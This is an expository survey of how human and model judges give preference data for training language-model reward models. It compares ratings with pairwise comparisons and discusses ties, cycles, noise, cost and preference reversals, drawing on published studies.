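Raters can favor a confident response when checking the facts takes effort. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on such choices scored a polished but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong answer, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data, so the example is better evidence about the reward model than about the raters.

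Length and confidence can also sway raters who score responses instead of comparing them. Comparison could make this bias worse by drawing attention to visible differences. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports that comparison amplifies the bias in model judges, but that doesn't establish the same effect in people.

### Ties and forced choices

When two responses seem equally good, a form can either allow a tie or force the rater to choose. A tie shows that the two responses should have similar scores. But human preference datasets seldom allow ties, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because ties seem uninformative. Forced choices can also show that the scores should be close, if many people judge the pair and split evenly. With one judgment per pair, the dataset records only a winner, which the rater may have chosen because of its position or length.

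Raters can declare ties often. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), they judged the final answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. Some raters declare ties more readily than others. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, reports tie rates from 0% to 25.7% across experts. Those who gave more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which may mean they were overlooking real differences.

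A tie option thus brings back a personal scale, because each rater has to decide how small a difference is too small to count. The Rao–Kupper model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies to Arena votes, represents this cutoff as a threshold t. A response wins only if its perceived lead exceeds t, which happens with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − t))), where d is its true lead. If two responses are equally good, they tie 24% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 46% of the time with a threshold of 1. Two raters with identical opinions could therefore give quite different numbers of ties.

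Analysts must then decide how to count ties. Suppose A wins 10 comparisons, B wins 5, and 85 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A 67% of the wins, a score gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 52.5%, a gap of only 0.10. Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as two comparisons with opposite results, which also pulls the scores together.

Ties also cause trouble when a project combines several raters. MultiPref has only two experts and two crowd workers per pair, so a split vote within either group needs a rule. Jha tried several rules and found that the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule. Among the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous and no rule was needed, they chose opposite winners in 9.2%.

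When a form records preference strength, researchers can also collect weak preferences and discard them later. Anthropic's researchers discarded preferences at the weakest level on their scale, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" choices. However, discarding weak preferences from training data may be wasteful. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence judgments improved their reward model less than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out.

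### Cycles

A rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has produced a cycle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people can do this systematically. He offered them a series of gambles, each with a slightly higher payoff and a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before. When choosing between adjacent gambles, some people ignored the small difference in odds and took the higher payoff. But they took the safer gamble when choosing between the first and last, because the difference in odds was too large to ignore.

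A rater's preferences among responses could also form a cycle. Imagine three answers of 50, 100 and 150 words, each with one more useful fact than the last. A rater might prefer the second to the first and the third to the second, because an extra fact seems worth 50 more words, but prefer the first to the third because the third seems too long in comparison. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a dataset of cycles in which different criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, decide different pairs. The researchers built those cycles from existing scores, so the dataset doesn't show how often real raters produce them.

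A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. Under its assumptions about how individual rankings vary, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A single cycle among many responses may do little harm, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that one language model's repeated choices can form cycles in the same way, by mixing several consistent orderings.

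Single scores can't represent a cycle because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C. The score differences around the loop, (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A), always add up to zero. In the example with three raters, matching each two-to-one majority requires a difference of about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a nonzero sum like this sets a minimum error for any set of scores.

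The Bradley–Terry model's best fit here gives all three responses the same score, as if nobody had any preference among them. The result is worse if the developers collect only the A–B and B–C pairs. The fitted scores then predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although two thirds of the raters prefer C to A.

How often true cycles occur is hard to measure because noise also produces cycles. If a judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three responses with neighbouring scores 0.5 apart produce a cycle 21% of the time. With neighbouring scores 2 apart, the rate is about 3%.

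Reported rates for model judges fall within this range. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports that 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many documents. Most cycles came from a few documents, typically ones whose summaries differed only subtly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise found more cycles when the compared models were closer in quality, as would be expected if the cycles came from noise.

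There is less evidence of cycles in human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work on them but notes that no curated dataset exists. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looks at triples of models in Arena votes where the first beat the second and the second beat the third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77.29% of cases. The other cases aren't necessarily cycles, because a majority based on few votes can easily be wrong. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) suggests that large departures from a single order are rare in other pairwise contests. Showing that a particular rater's preferences form a true cycle would require asking that rater about the same three pairs many times.

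### The number of pairs

A set of n responses to a prompt makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses make 6 pairs and twenty make 190. A rater who sees the 45 pairs of ten responses one at a time reads 90 texts, while a rater who scores each response separately reads ten. Most projects therefore judge only some of the pairs. The argument-quality dataset that Ocampo and colleagues use contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Comparing every pair within each topic would have taken more than 39,000 comparisons, but the dataset has 13,952. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so inter-rater agreement can't be calculated.

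Ranking several responses at once is quicker than comparing them pair by pair, but the resulting pairs are not independent judgments. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, then A over C follows. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 separate yes-or-no choices could carry up to 36. A ranking also can't record a cycle, in which the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Misreading one of the nine responses can make all eight pairs that include it wrong.

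When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass. It learned peculiarities of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine was contributing to eight separate updates. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation because the reward model had to process each response only once.

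## Which format tells more per judgment

Comparisons can provide more information than ratings, even though researchers can turn ratings into comparisons but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) explain why in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*

The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a dataset cannot add information about the thing it measures. The theorem applies to comparisons calculated from ratings. But a person who compares two responses directly doesn't seem to score each one and then subtract. The comparison is a separate measurement with its own noise. Similarly, a balance can show which of two parcels is heavier even if a cheap kitchen scale gives both the same weight.

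### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either give a number for every item or pick the item with the larger number from each pair. They turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error, and checked both sets the same way.

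| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons derived from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
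| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks the "errors" are disagreements between workers.

Direct comparisons produced fewer errors on every task. They were also faster, but the times cover a whole task, and workers who saw the items in pairs probably had fewer answers to enter.

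The differences were largest in tasks where people find it hard to estimate numbers. Few people can state the frequency of a piano note, but many can hear which of two notes is higher. Rating a language model's response is more like rating taglines or search results, where comparisons led by only two and five percentage points, respectively.

### How much noise comparisons can have and still win

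Comparisons can contain fewer errors than ratings and still give worse estimates of quality, because each comparison has only two possible outcomes. To study this tradeoff, Shah and colleagues assume that every item has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σc. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, in which each one shows only whether the difference between two items' qualities, plus an error with standard deviation σo, is positive or negative.

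They judge each format by its minimax error. The worst-case error of a method for estimating the qualities is its largest expected squared error over all possible sets of true qualities. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

Suppose there are d items and n judgments, spread evenly. For ratings, the minimax error per item is dσc²/n, which is just the variance of an average of n/d ratings. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove only that the error lies between two bounds:

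0.0008κ × dσo²/n and (5/κ²) × dσo²/n

Here κ is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better item wins when the two items are as far apart as the model allows.

Both formats have the factor d/n, so it cancels out when they are compared. Once there are enough judgments, the better format depends on the noise levels and the spread of the items, not the number of judgments. Comparisons are certain to be better if 5σo²/κ² is smaller than σc². Because κ is never more than 1/4, this requires the noise in ratings to have at least nine times the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons. Ratings are certain to be better only if σc is below about 1.4% of σo. Nearly every realistic case lies between these limits, so the theorem shows that comparisons are better if their noise is low enough but doesn't provide a usable threshold.

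There is a clear threshold for the simpler problem of deciding which of two responses is better. Subtracting one rating from the other gives an error with standard deviation √2 × σc. One comparison is therefore right more often than a pair of ratings if σo is less than √2 × σc, even if the comparison is noisier than a single rating. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition.

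It is harder to learn from comparisons how far apart the responses are. Imagine that one rater reports the difference as a number and another, with the same noise, reports only which response is ahead. Over many judgments, the second rater needs this many comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as one number from the first:

| True gap, as a multiple of the noise | How often the better response wins | Comparisons needed per number |
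|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69 |

Comparisons keep most of the information when two responses are close. When one response wins nearly every time, further wins add very little information about the size of its lead. If the numbers people give have twice the standard deviation of their choices, the figures in the last column fall to a quarter of their values. Comparisons then provide more information than numbers in the first two rows and less in the last two.

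Shah and colleagues also tested how well groups of five workers estimated the true values, drawing groups repeatedly from each format for the three tasks that suited this test. With all values on a scale from −1 to 1, comparisons gave about half the squared error of numerical answers for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a slightly lower error for pitch (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes, numerical answers had the slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

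They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. This is difficult with language models because the true helpfulness of a response isn't known. A developer could instead measure how consistently raters repeat their judgments, but that wouldn't reveal errors that a rater makes every time.

The error also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extend the theory to a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. Comparing all pairs equally often gives the lowest possible error, apart from a constant factor, and so does comparing every item with a single reference item. A chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, gives a much larger error because uncertainty accumulates along it. For a fixed number of judgments, the total squared error grows with the square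 of the number of items in the first two designs and at least as fast as the cube in a chain.

Shah and colleagues also consider raters who pick the best of several items. For small sets, this changes the error only by a constant factor. In best–worst scaling, a related format, raters pick both the best and the worst item in a set. With four items, those two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs, all except the middle two items.

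### Translations: ratings train the better system

A study of machine translation found little difference in how reliably people used the two formats, but ratings were more useful for training. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations. They chose pairs of similar length that differed in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the pairs, with the option of giving no preference. The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to check each rater's consistency.

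They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Judgments | Agreement between raters | Consistency within raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardized | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardized ratings, most consistent raters only | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Comparisons, most consistent raters only | 0.39 | 0.73 |
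| Standardized ratings, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Comparisons, without the most disputed translations | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Before any filtering, raters agreed with one another about equally in both formats. Standardizing the ratings raised agreement on them significantly, but it was not significantly higher than agreement on the comparisons. People seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, though with so few raters the difference could be chance (p = 0.16).

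Which format comes out ahead depends on how the data are filtered. Among the most consistent participants, the figure was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but Kreutzer and colleagues used a different cutoff for each format, which kept eight of the 16 people who rated and five of the 14 who compared. When they dropped disputed translations instead, keeping at least 70% of the items, comparisons came out slightly ahead.

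The people who compared may have been consistent in their own judgments but disagreed with each other because some put fluency first and others accuracy. The students found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant "very easy", against 4.8 for rating. Those who compared had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad. Those who rated struggled to weigh different types of error, especially in long sentences with a few serious mistakes.

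Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgment, using a regression for the standardized ratings and the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. Because the human data was so small, they mixed in 90,000 translations with automatic scores. They tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations, checking how well the predicted rewards tracked the amount of editing that each translation would need to match a human one. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. (The paper reports these as negative numbers, because a good translation needs less editing.)

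Ratings had the same advantage when the researchers replaced the human judgments with automatic scores, with correlations of 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for pairs, so human noise probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The test may have favored ratings because it required the reward models to order translations of different sentences, whereas the raters had only compared translations of the same sentence. The 800 translations also supplied twice as many ratings as pairs.

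Finally, they used the reward models to train a translation system. The system began with a BLEU score of 27.0, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. It reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training on the ratings without a reward model gave only 27.5. These gains are small next to the improvement of up to 7 points that the researchers got from human translations of the talks. Still, 800 translations with fairly careful ratings were enough to improve the system, whereas an earlier project had failed to improve one with 148,000 careless star ratings from users of a shopping site.

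### Paintings: comparisons agree better

Comparisons did better than ratings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the study of aesthetic judgments. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged paintings in both formats. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique.

The experts used the 1-to-5 scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement between experts with Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. W was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings.

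Some experts being stricter than others can't explain this difference, because adding a point to all of a person's scores leaves their ranking unchanged. The number of judgments might explain some of it, since each expert gave 50 ratings but 612 comparisons per aspect, and occasional slips matter less among 612 judgments. Many of the 50 paintings also had to tie in the ratings, because there were only five possible scores.

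A comparison of single judgments avoids the first problem. The researchers used each expert's ratings to work out a win, loss or tie for the same 612 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 for the direct comparisons and 0.31 for those derived from ratings. The coarse scale still puts ratings at a disadvantage. The experts had also rated all the paintings at least two days before comparing them, so they knew the paintings better when they made the comparisons.

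The researchers then combined the formats. For each type and aspect, they chose up to six paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They used these as fixed points on the scale from 1 to 5 and placed the other paintings using the comparisons. To check the result, they calculated the scores with two statistical methods. The two sets differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. Both methods put the paintings in nearly the same order. This shows that a few reliable ratings can give comparisons a stable scale, but both methods used the same judgments, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

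### Why the studies disagree

Subject matter alone doesn't explain why ratings did about as well as comparisons for translations but not for paintings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* cites a finding by Song and colleagues that raters agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

How close the items are has a large effect. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people how well captions described images. Each person answered ten questions in each of three tasks:

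| Task | Average gap between the items, on a 5-point scale | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Rate single captions, then derive comparisons | 1.4 | 85% |
| Compare two captions of different images | 2.6 | 95% |
| Compare two captions of the same image | 1.2 | 90% |

The gaps come from the average scores that other people had given the captions in an existing dataset. The 95% agreement is partly due to easy pairs, some of which set a nearly perfect caption against a plainly wrong one. The comparisons of the same image are a better match for the ratings, and the lead there falls from ten percentage points to five. Minni and colleagues also left out every pair that a rater had scored equally, which probably removed many of the hardest pairs and made the ratings look better than they were. The result therefore favors comparisons slightly, but it comes from only eight people and a few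 questions.

The choice of statistic can by itself create a difference in agreement between the two formats. All five experts agreed on 42% of the pairs of paintings but gave the same rating only 6% of the time. Much of this gap comes from the number of possible answers, since five people answering at random would all match on one in 81 comparisons with ties but on only one in 625 ratings from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, but Kreutzer and colleagues applied it to ratings in a form that treats 4 against 5 as a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Comparisons of two translations have no such range of disagreement, so the study's alphas of 0.23 and 0.24 for the two formats don't measure quite the same thing.

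Standardization helps only ratings, so a study that skips it will tend to make ratings look worse. Removing inconsistent raters also helped ratings most in the translation study, because more of the people who gave ratings were inconsistent. A project that can't identify inconsistent raters, for example because each user gives only one judgment, won't get that benefit.

Minni and colleagues also trained models on comparisons that they had calculated from a dataset of 68,217 caption ratings. Here the data processing inequality does apply, so the comparisons could not contain more information than the ratings. The rank correlation with human scores was still 0.80 for the model trained on comparisons, against 0.81 for the one trained on the same number of ratings. Each comparison used the average scores of two captions, with about four ratings behind each average, so it was much less noisy than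 a single person's choice would be. This may explain why the difference was so small.

### Time and cost

Whether comparisons are faster than ratings depends on the task. In the caption study, a rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5. Most of the difference came from one slow participant, without whom the averages were 9.0 seconds for rating and 8.9 for comparing captions of different images. Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires about twice as much reading. They also cite Bethi and colleagues' study of paintings, in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10.

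Reading time matters more for language models, whose responses can run to several pages. Suppose a rater needs 30 seconds to read an answer, 15 seconds to settle on a score, and 5 seconds to pick a winner. A rating then takes 45 seconds. A comparison takes 65 seconds, or 44% longer, because the rater has to read two answers. With one-line captions that take 3 seconds to read, a rating would take 18 seconds and a comparison 11.

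The number of judgments can affect total time more than the time each one takes. The experts in the painting study spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. Ratings averaged roughly 7 seconds each and comparisons 8, so nearly all of the extra time went into making more than 12 times as many comparisons as ratings.

The hours spent on comparisons improved the ranking less than the agreement figures suggest. One expert spent about 7 hours on comparisons, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts together spent about an hour and a half on ratings, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. This test somewhat favors the three experts, because they make up most of the panel they are compared with. But it suggests that a project with a fixed budget might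 do better to hire more people to rate than to have one person compare hundreds of pairs.

### Model judges

Developers can measure a model judge's noise in each format more easily than a person's, because a model can produce thousands of judgments quickly. Zhao and colleagues had experts score 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to judge the same texts in both formats. They report that ranking responses by the model's ratings was 4.5 times as noisy as having the model compare them directly.

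The ratio is so large because the model's ratings barely tracked the experts' scores. When the experts scored a text one point higher, the model rated it only 0.028 points higher, and it gave 42% of the texts a 3. Zhao and colleagues divided the scatter in the ratings by 0.028 to express the noise on the experts' scale. The result was a standard deviation of 35.7 on a scale only four points wide. The standard deviation for comparisons was 7.9.

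The difference is less impressive when expressed as rates of correct choices. For two texts one point apart, a standard deviation of 35.7 means that ratings pick the better text about 51% of the time, while the model's direct comparisons were right 55% of the time. The comparisons were right 64% of the time for gaps of two and three points, but only 56% for gaps of four, where the same calculation makes ratings only 1.4 times as noisy as comparisons. The headline figure of 4.5 times comes from the one-point gap.

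Zhao and colleagues were testing an assumption behind their own training method, Elo-Evolve, in which a language model earns rewards by beating other models in comparisons. After 500 training steps, the Elo-Evolve model won 51.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, while a model trained on scores won 49.0%. But the difference can't be attributed to the format alone, because the two methods used different models to assign rewards, and only Elo-Evolve is described as withholding the reward from responses much longer than the opponent's.

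They also argue that, in principle, comparisons need only about 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε, while scores need about 1/ε². But Shah and colleagues prove that when both formats are noisy and the aim is to estimate quality, adding judgments reduces error at the same rate in both.

The noise ratio for Qwen3-14B is weak evidence about human raters. Human ratings are noisy, but in the caption study the average of eight people's scores correlated at 0.93 with the dataset's scores, while the model's ratings were almost unrelated to the experts' scores. The ratio also comes from a single judge, so it can't show how much comparisons help when some raters are stricter than others.

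## Why ratings and choices often disagree about the same responses

Asking which format is noisier makes sense only if both measure the same thing, as Shah and colleagues assume in their theory. But people might rate response A higher and still pick response B when they see the two side by side. Collecting more judgments will average out this disagreement if it comes from noise, but will make it clearer if the format changes which qualities people care about.

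### Two formats, 500 pairs

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses. They took about 5,200 prompts from three public collections and had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, write five responses to each. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs, with ties allowed. Under the guidelines, raters were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and also use their own judgment.

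For the human part, the researchers drew 500 pairs at random. Thirteen people compared the pairs and 13 other people rated the 1,000 responses one at a time, with four people judging each item. Bansal and colleagues combined the judgments of three of the four, and turned the ratings into verdicts by counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The two formats then gave these verdicts:

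| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 wins | Comparison: response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: response 1 wins** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: response 2 wins** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Verdicts from the two formats matched on 40.6% of pairs and differed on 59.4%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, they differed on 58%. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures. These results are the source of the often-repeated claim that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time.

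Most of that disagreement involves a tie. Adding up the cells shows that one format produced a tie and the other a winner on 45.0% of pairs, while the two produced opposite winners on 14.2%. When both produced a winner, they disagreed 34% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips.

The 40.6% match is not much better than chance. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same shares of ties and wins would match on about 33% of the pairs. This figure comes from multiplying the two formats' shares for each verdict in the published table, then adding the three products. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human verdicts score about 0.11. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores about 0.06, since its verdicts matched 42% of the time and chance alone would produce 38%.

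Ties also came about differently in each format. The comparison form included an instruction to use the "equal" option sparingly. In the ratings, two responses tied whenever they got the same score, and this was likely to happen because about 80% of the scores were above 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo had no "equal" option. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order, so many of its ties may reflect sensitivity to order.

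Leaving out ties can hide much of this kind of disagreement. *Style Over Substance* (2023) discusses a well-known figure of about 80% agreement between model judges and crowd workers, which falls to about 60% when ties and inconsistent judgments are included.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two groups of people who use the same format will also disagree. To find out how much the format itself matters, the researchers would have needed a new group to repeat the ratings or the comparisons, but they don't report doing this.

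The nearest substitute is the agreement among the people who made comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices agreed with the others' 62.7% of the time, with half credit for ties. Scoring the table above in a similar way, with half credit when only one format gave a tie, produces 63.1% agreement between the formats. Unrelated verdicts would agree about 56% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to have reduced agreement no more than changing the person did.

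The two figures aren't fully comparable because one person's choices are noisier than the combined judgment of three people. Two groups that both made comparisons would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, so the format may have a real effect, though probably a much smaller one than "60% disagreement" suggests.

The researchers checked whether the result depended on which three of the four raters they used. Across these groups of three, the disagreement had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. But any two of the groups share two raters, so this did not test the result with new raters.

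The pairs on which ratings and choices disagreed were also closer in quality, as one would expect from noise. The human ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when the higher-rated response was also the one chosen, and by 1.28 points when the other response was chosen. All the responses came from the same small model, so many pairs were probably close to begin with.

Close pairs can cause contradictions even when the format stays the same. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports an experiment that showed model judges the same two texts in both orders. Their contradictions were concentrated on pairs that people had judged close together, but every judge also contradicted itself on some pairs that people had judged far apart.

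Even more capable model judges still give ratings and comparisons that disagree. In a small check by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed 50% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread inconsistency between scores and comparisons in all the models it covers, particularly on the harder part of its test. Human judges were also inconsistent there, even when making only comparisons.

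### What raters said about their judgments

Noise can't easily explain every disagreement. For 50 prompts, Bansal and colleagues asked new raters to explain their judgments, again with separate groups for ratings and comparisons. For one prompt, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and the word "peeling", following a long list of rules. Neither response contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the responses chose the second, and one of them said it managed to make a riddle while the first was boring.

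The people who rated the responses one at a time checked them against the rules instead. They gave the second response, which had won the comparison, scores of 2, 1 and 2, and the first response scores of 4, 4 and 5. The two groups probably disagreed because a rule broken by both responses doesn't help anyone choose between them, so the people comparing looked for some other difference. People who see only one response have no such reason to overlook a broken rule.

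It is less clear whether the formats favour different qualities in general. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher ratings to denser responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. The researchers describe the opposite in the "peeling" example, where density helped the second response in the comparison and hurt it in the ratings. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the preferred and rejected responses in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and longer responses didn't get higher ratings.

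### Separating the number from the side-by-side view

Unlike a person comparing two responses, a person rating one gives a score instead of choosing and sees only that response. Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these two differences by showing raters both responses and asking them to score each from 1 to 7. They converted these scores into verdicts on which response was better, then compared them with the verdicts from the single ratings. The two sets of verdicts disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs.

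Single ratings disagreed with side-by-side ratings almost as much as they did with comparisons, although the raters entered numbers both times. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses together. This is plausible, but a second round of single ratings might have disagreed with the first nearly as often. The paper also doesn't say whether the same people gave both sets of scores. Checking the side-by-side ratings against the comparisons would have helped, because raters see both responses in each case and only the type of answer differs.

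*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closer to that test. Raters saw both responses to a prompt and gave each its HelpSteer2 scores, from 0 to 4. The same raters then had to choose the better response, say whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explain why. They couldn't declare a tie, though they could say that neither response was valid. The researchers converted the choices to numbers from −3 to 3 and averaged them across raters.

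The formats agreed closely here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. Strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points 93.4% of the time, and slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point.

Several features of the project could have raised this correlation. The raters had just scored both responses, and people usually want their answers to be consistent. The researchers also kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three were far apart. Before this filtering, the chance-corrected agreement between raters on the preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 afterwards, and to 0.878 once the researchers also removed the pairs with no clear overall preference.

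Small disagreements also affect a correlation less than they affect the count of matching verdicts that Bansal and colleagues used. If two responses get the same score but a rater slightly prefers one, the correlation barely drops, whereas Bansal and colleagues would count a full disagreement.

When two responses in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness score, raters still shared a preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that comparisons can pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. This is probably partly right, but raters who have to choose will pick a winner even when they are guessing. If three raters guess between the two "slightly better" options, all three will agree 25% of the time. If four guess and the researchers keep the three most similar answers, those three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five raters they will always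 agree. Each pair went to three to five raters, so guessing could account for a good part of the 45.5%.

The preferences favored the second response by 5.1 points, and the ratings favored it by a similar margin. Raters gave the second response the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Whether the cause was the order or the quality of the responses, it affected both kinds of judgment about equally.

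HelpSteer2-Preference can't show why Bansal and colleagues found so much more disagreement, because the two projects differ in too many ways. HelpSteer2-Preference had the same people rate and choose, and always showed them both responses. Bansal and colleagues used different people for ratings and choices, and also changed whether they saw one response or both. But the high correlation between ratings and choices in HelpSteer2-Preference does show that asking for a number doesn't by itself make people contradict their choices.

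### Preference reversals in psychology

Psychologists had studied similar contradictions, called preference reversals, for decades before language models. In the classic experiments, people consider two gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer gamble but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one.

A standard explanation is that the prize weighs more heavily when people must answer with an amount of money, because the prize is also an amount of money. Another classic finding is that the most important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a value that would make the options equally attractive. Both explanations concern the type of answer people give.

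Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, produced preference reversals without changing the type of answer. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more on average. The difference between these two groups was not quite statistically significant on its own, but the change in preference between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one clearly was.

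Another experiment concerned two candidates for a programming job that required an unfamiliar computer language called KY. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries that participants were willing to pay:

| Candidate | Salary when participants saw both | Salary when participants saw one |
|---|---|---|
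| 70 KY programs written, grade average of 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 KY programs written, grade average of 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

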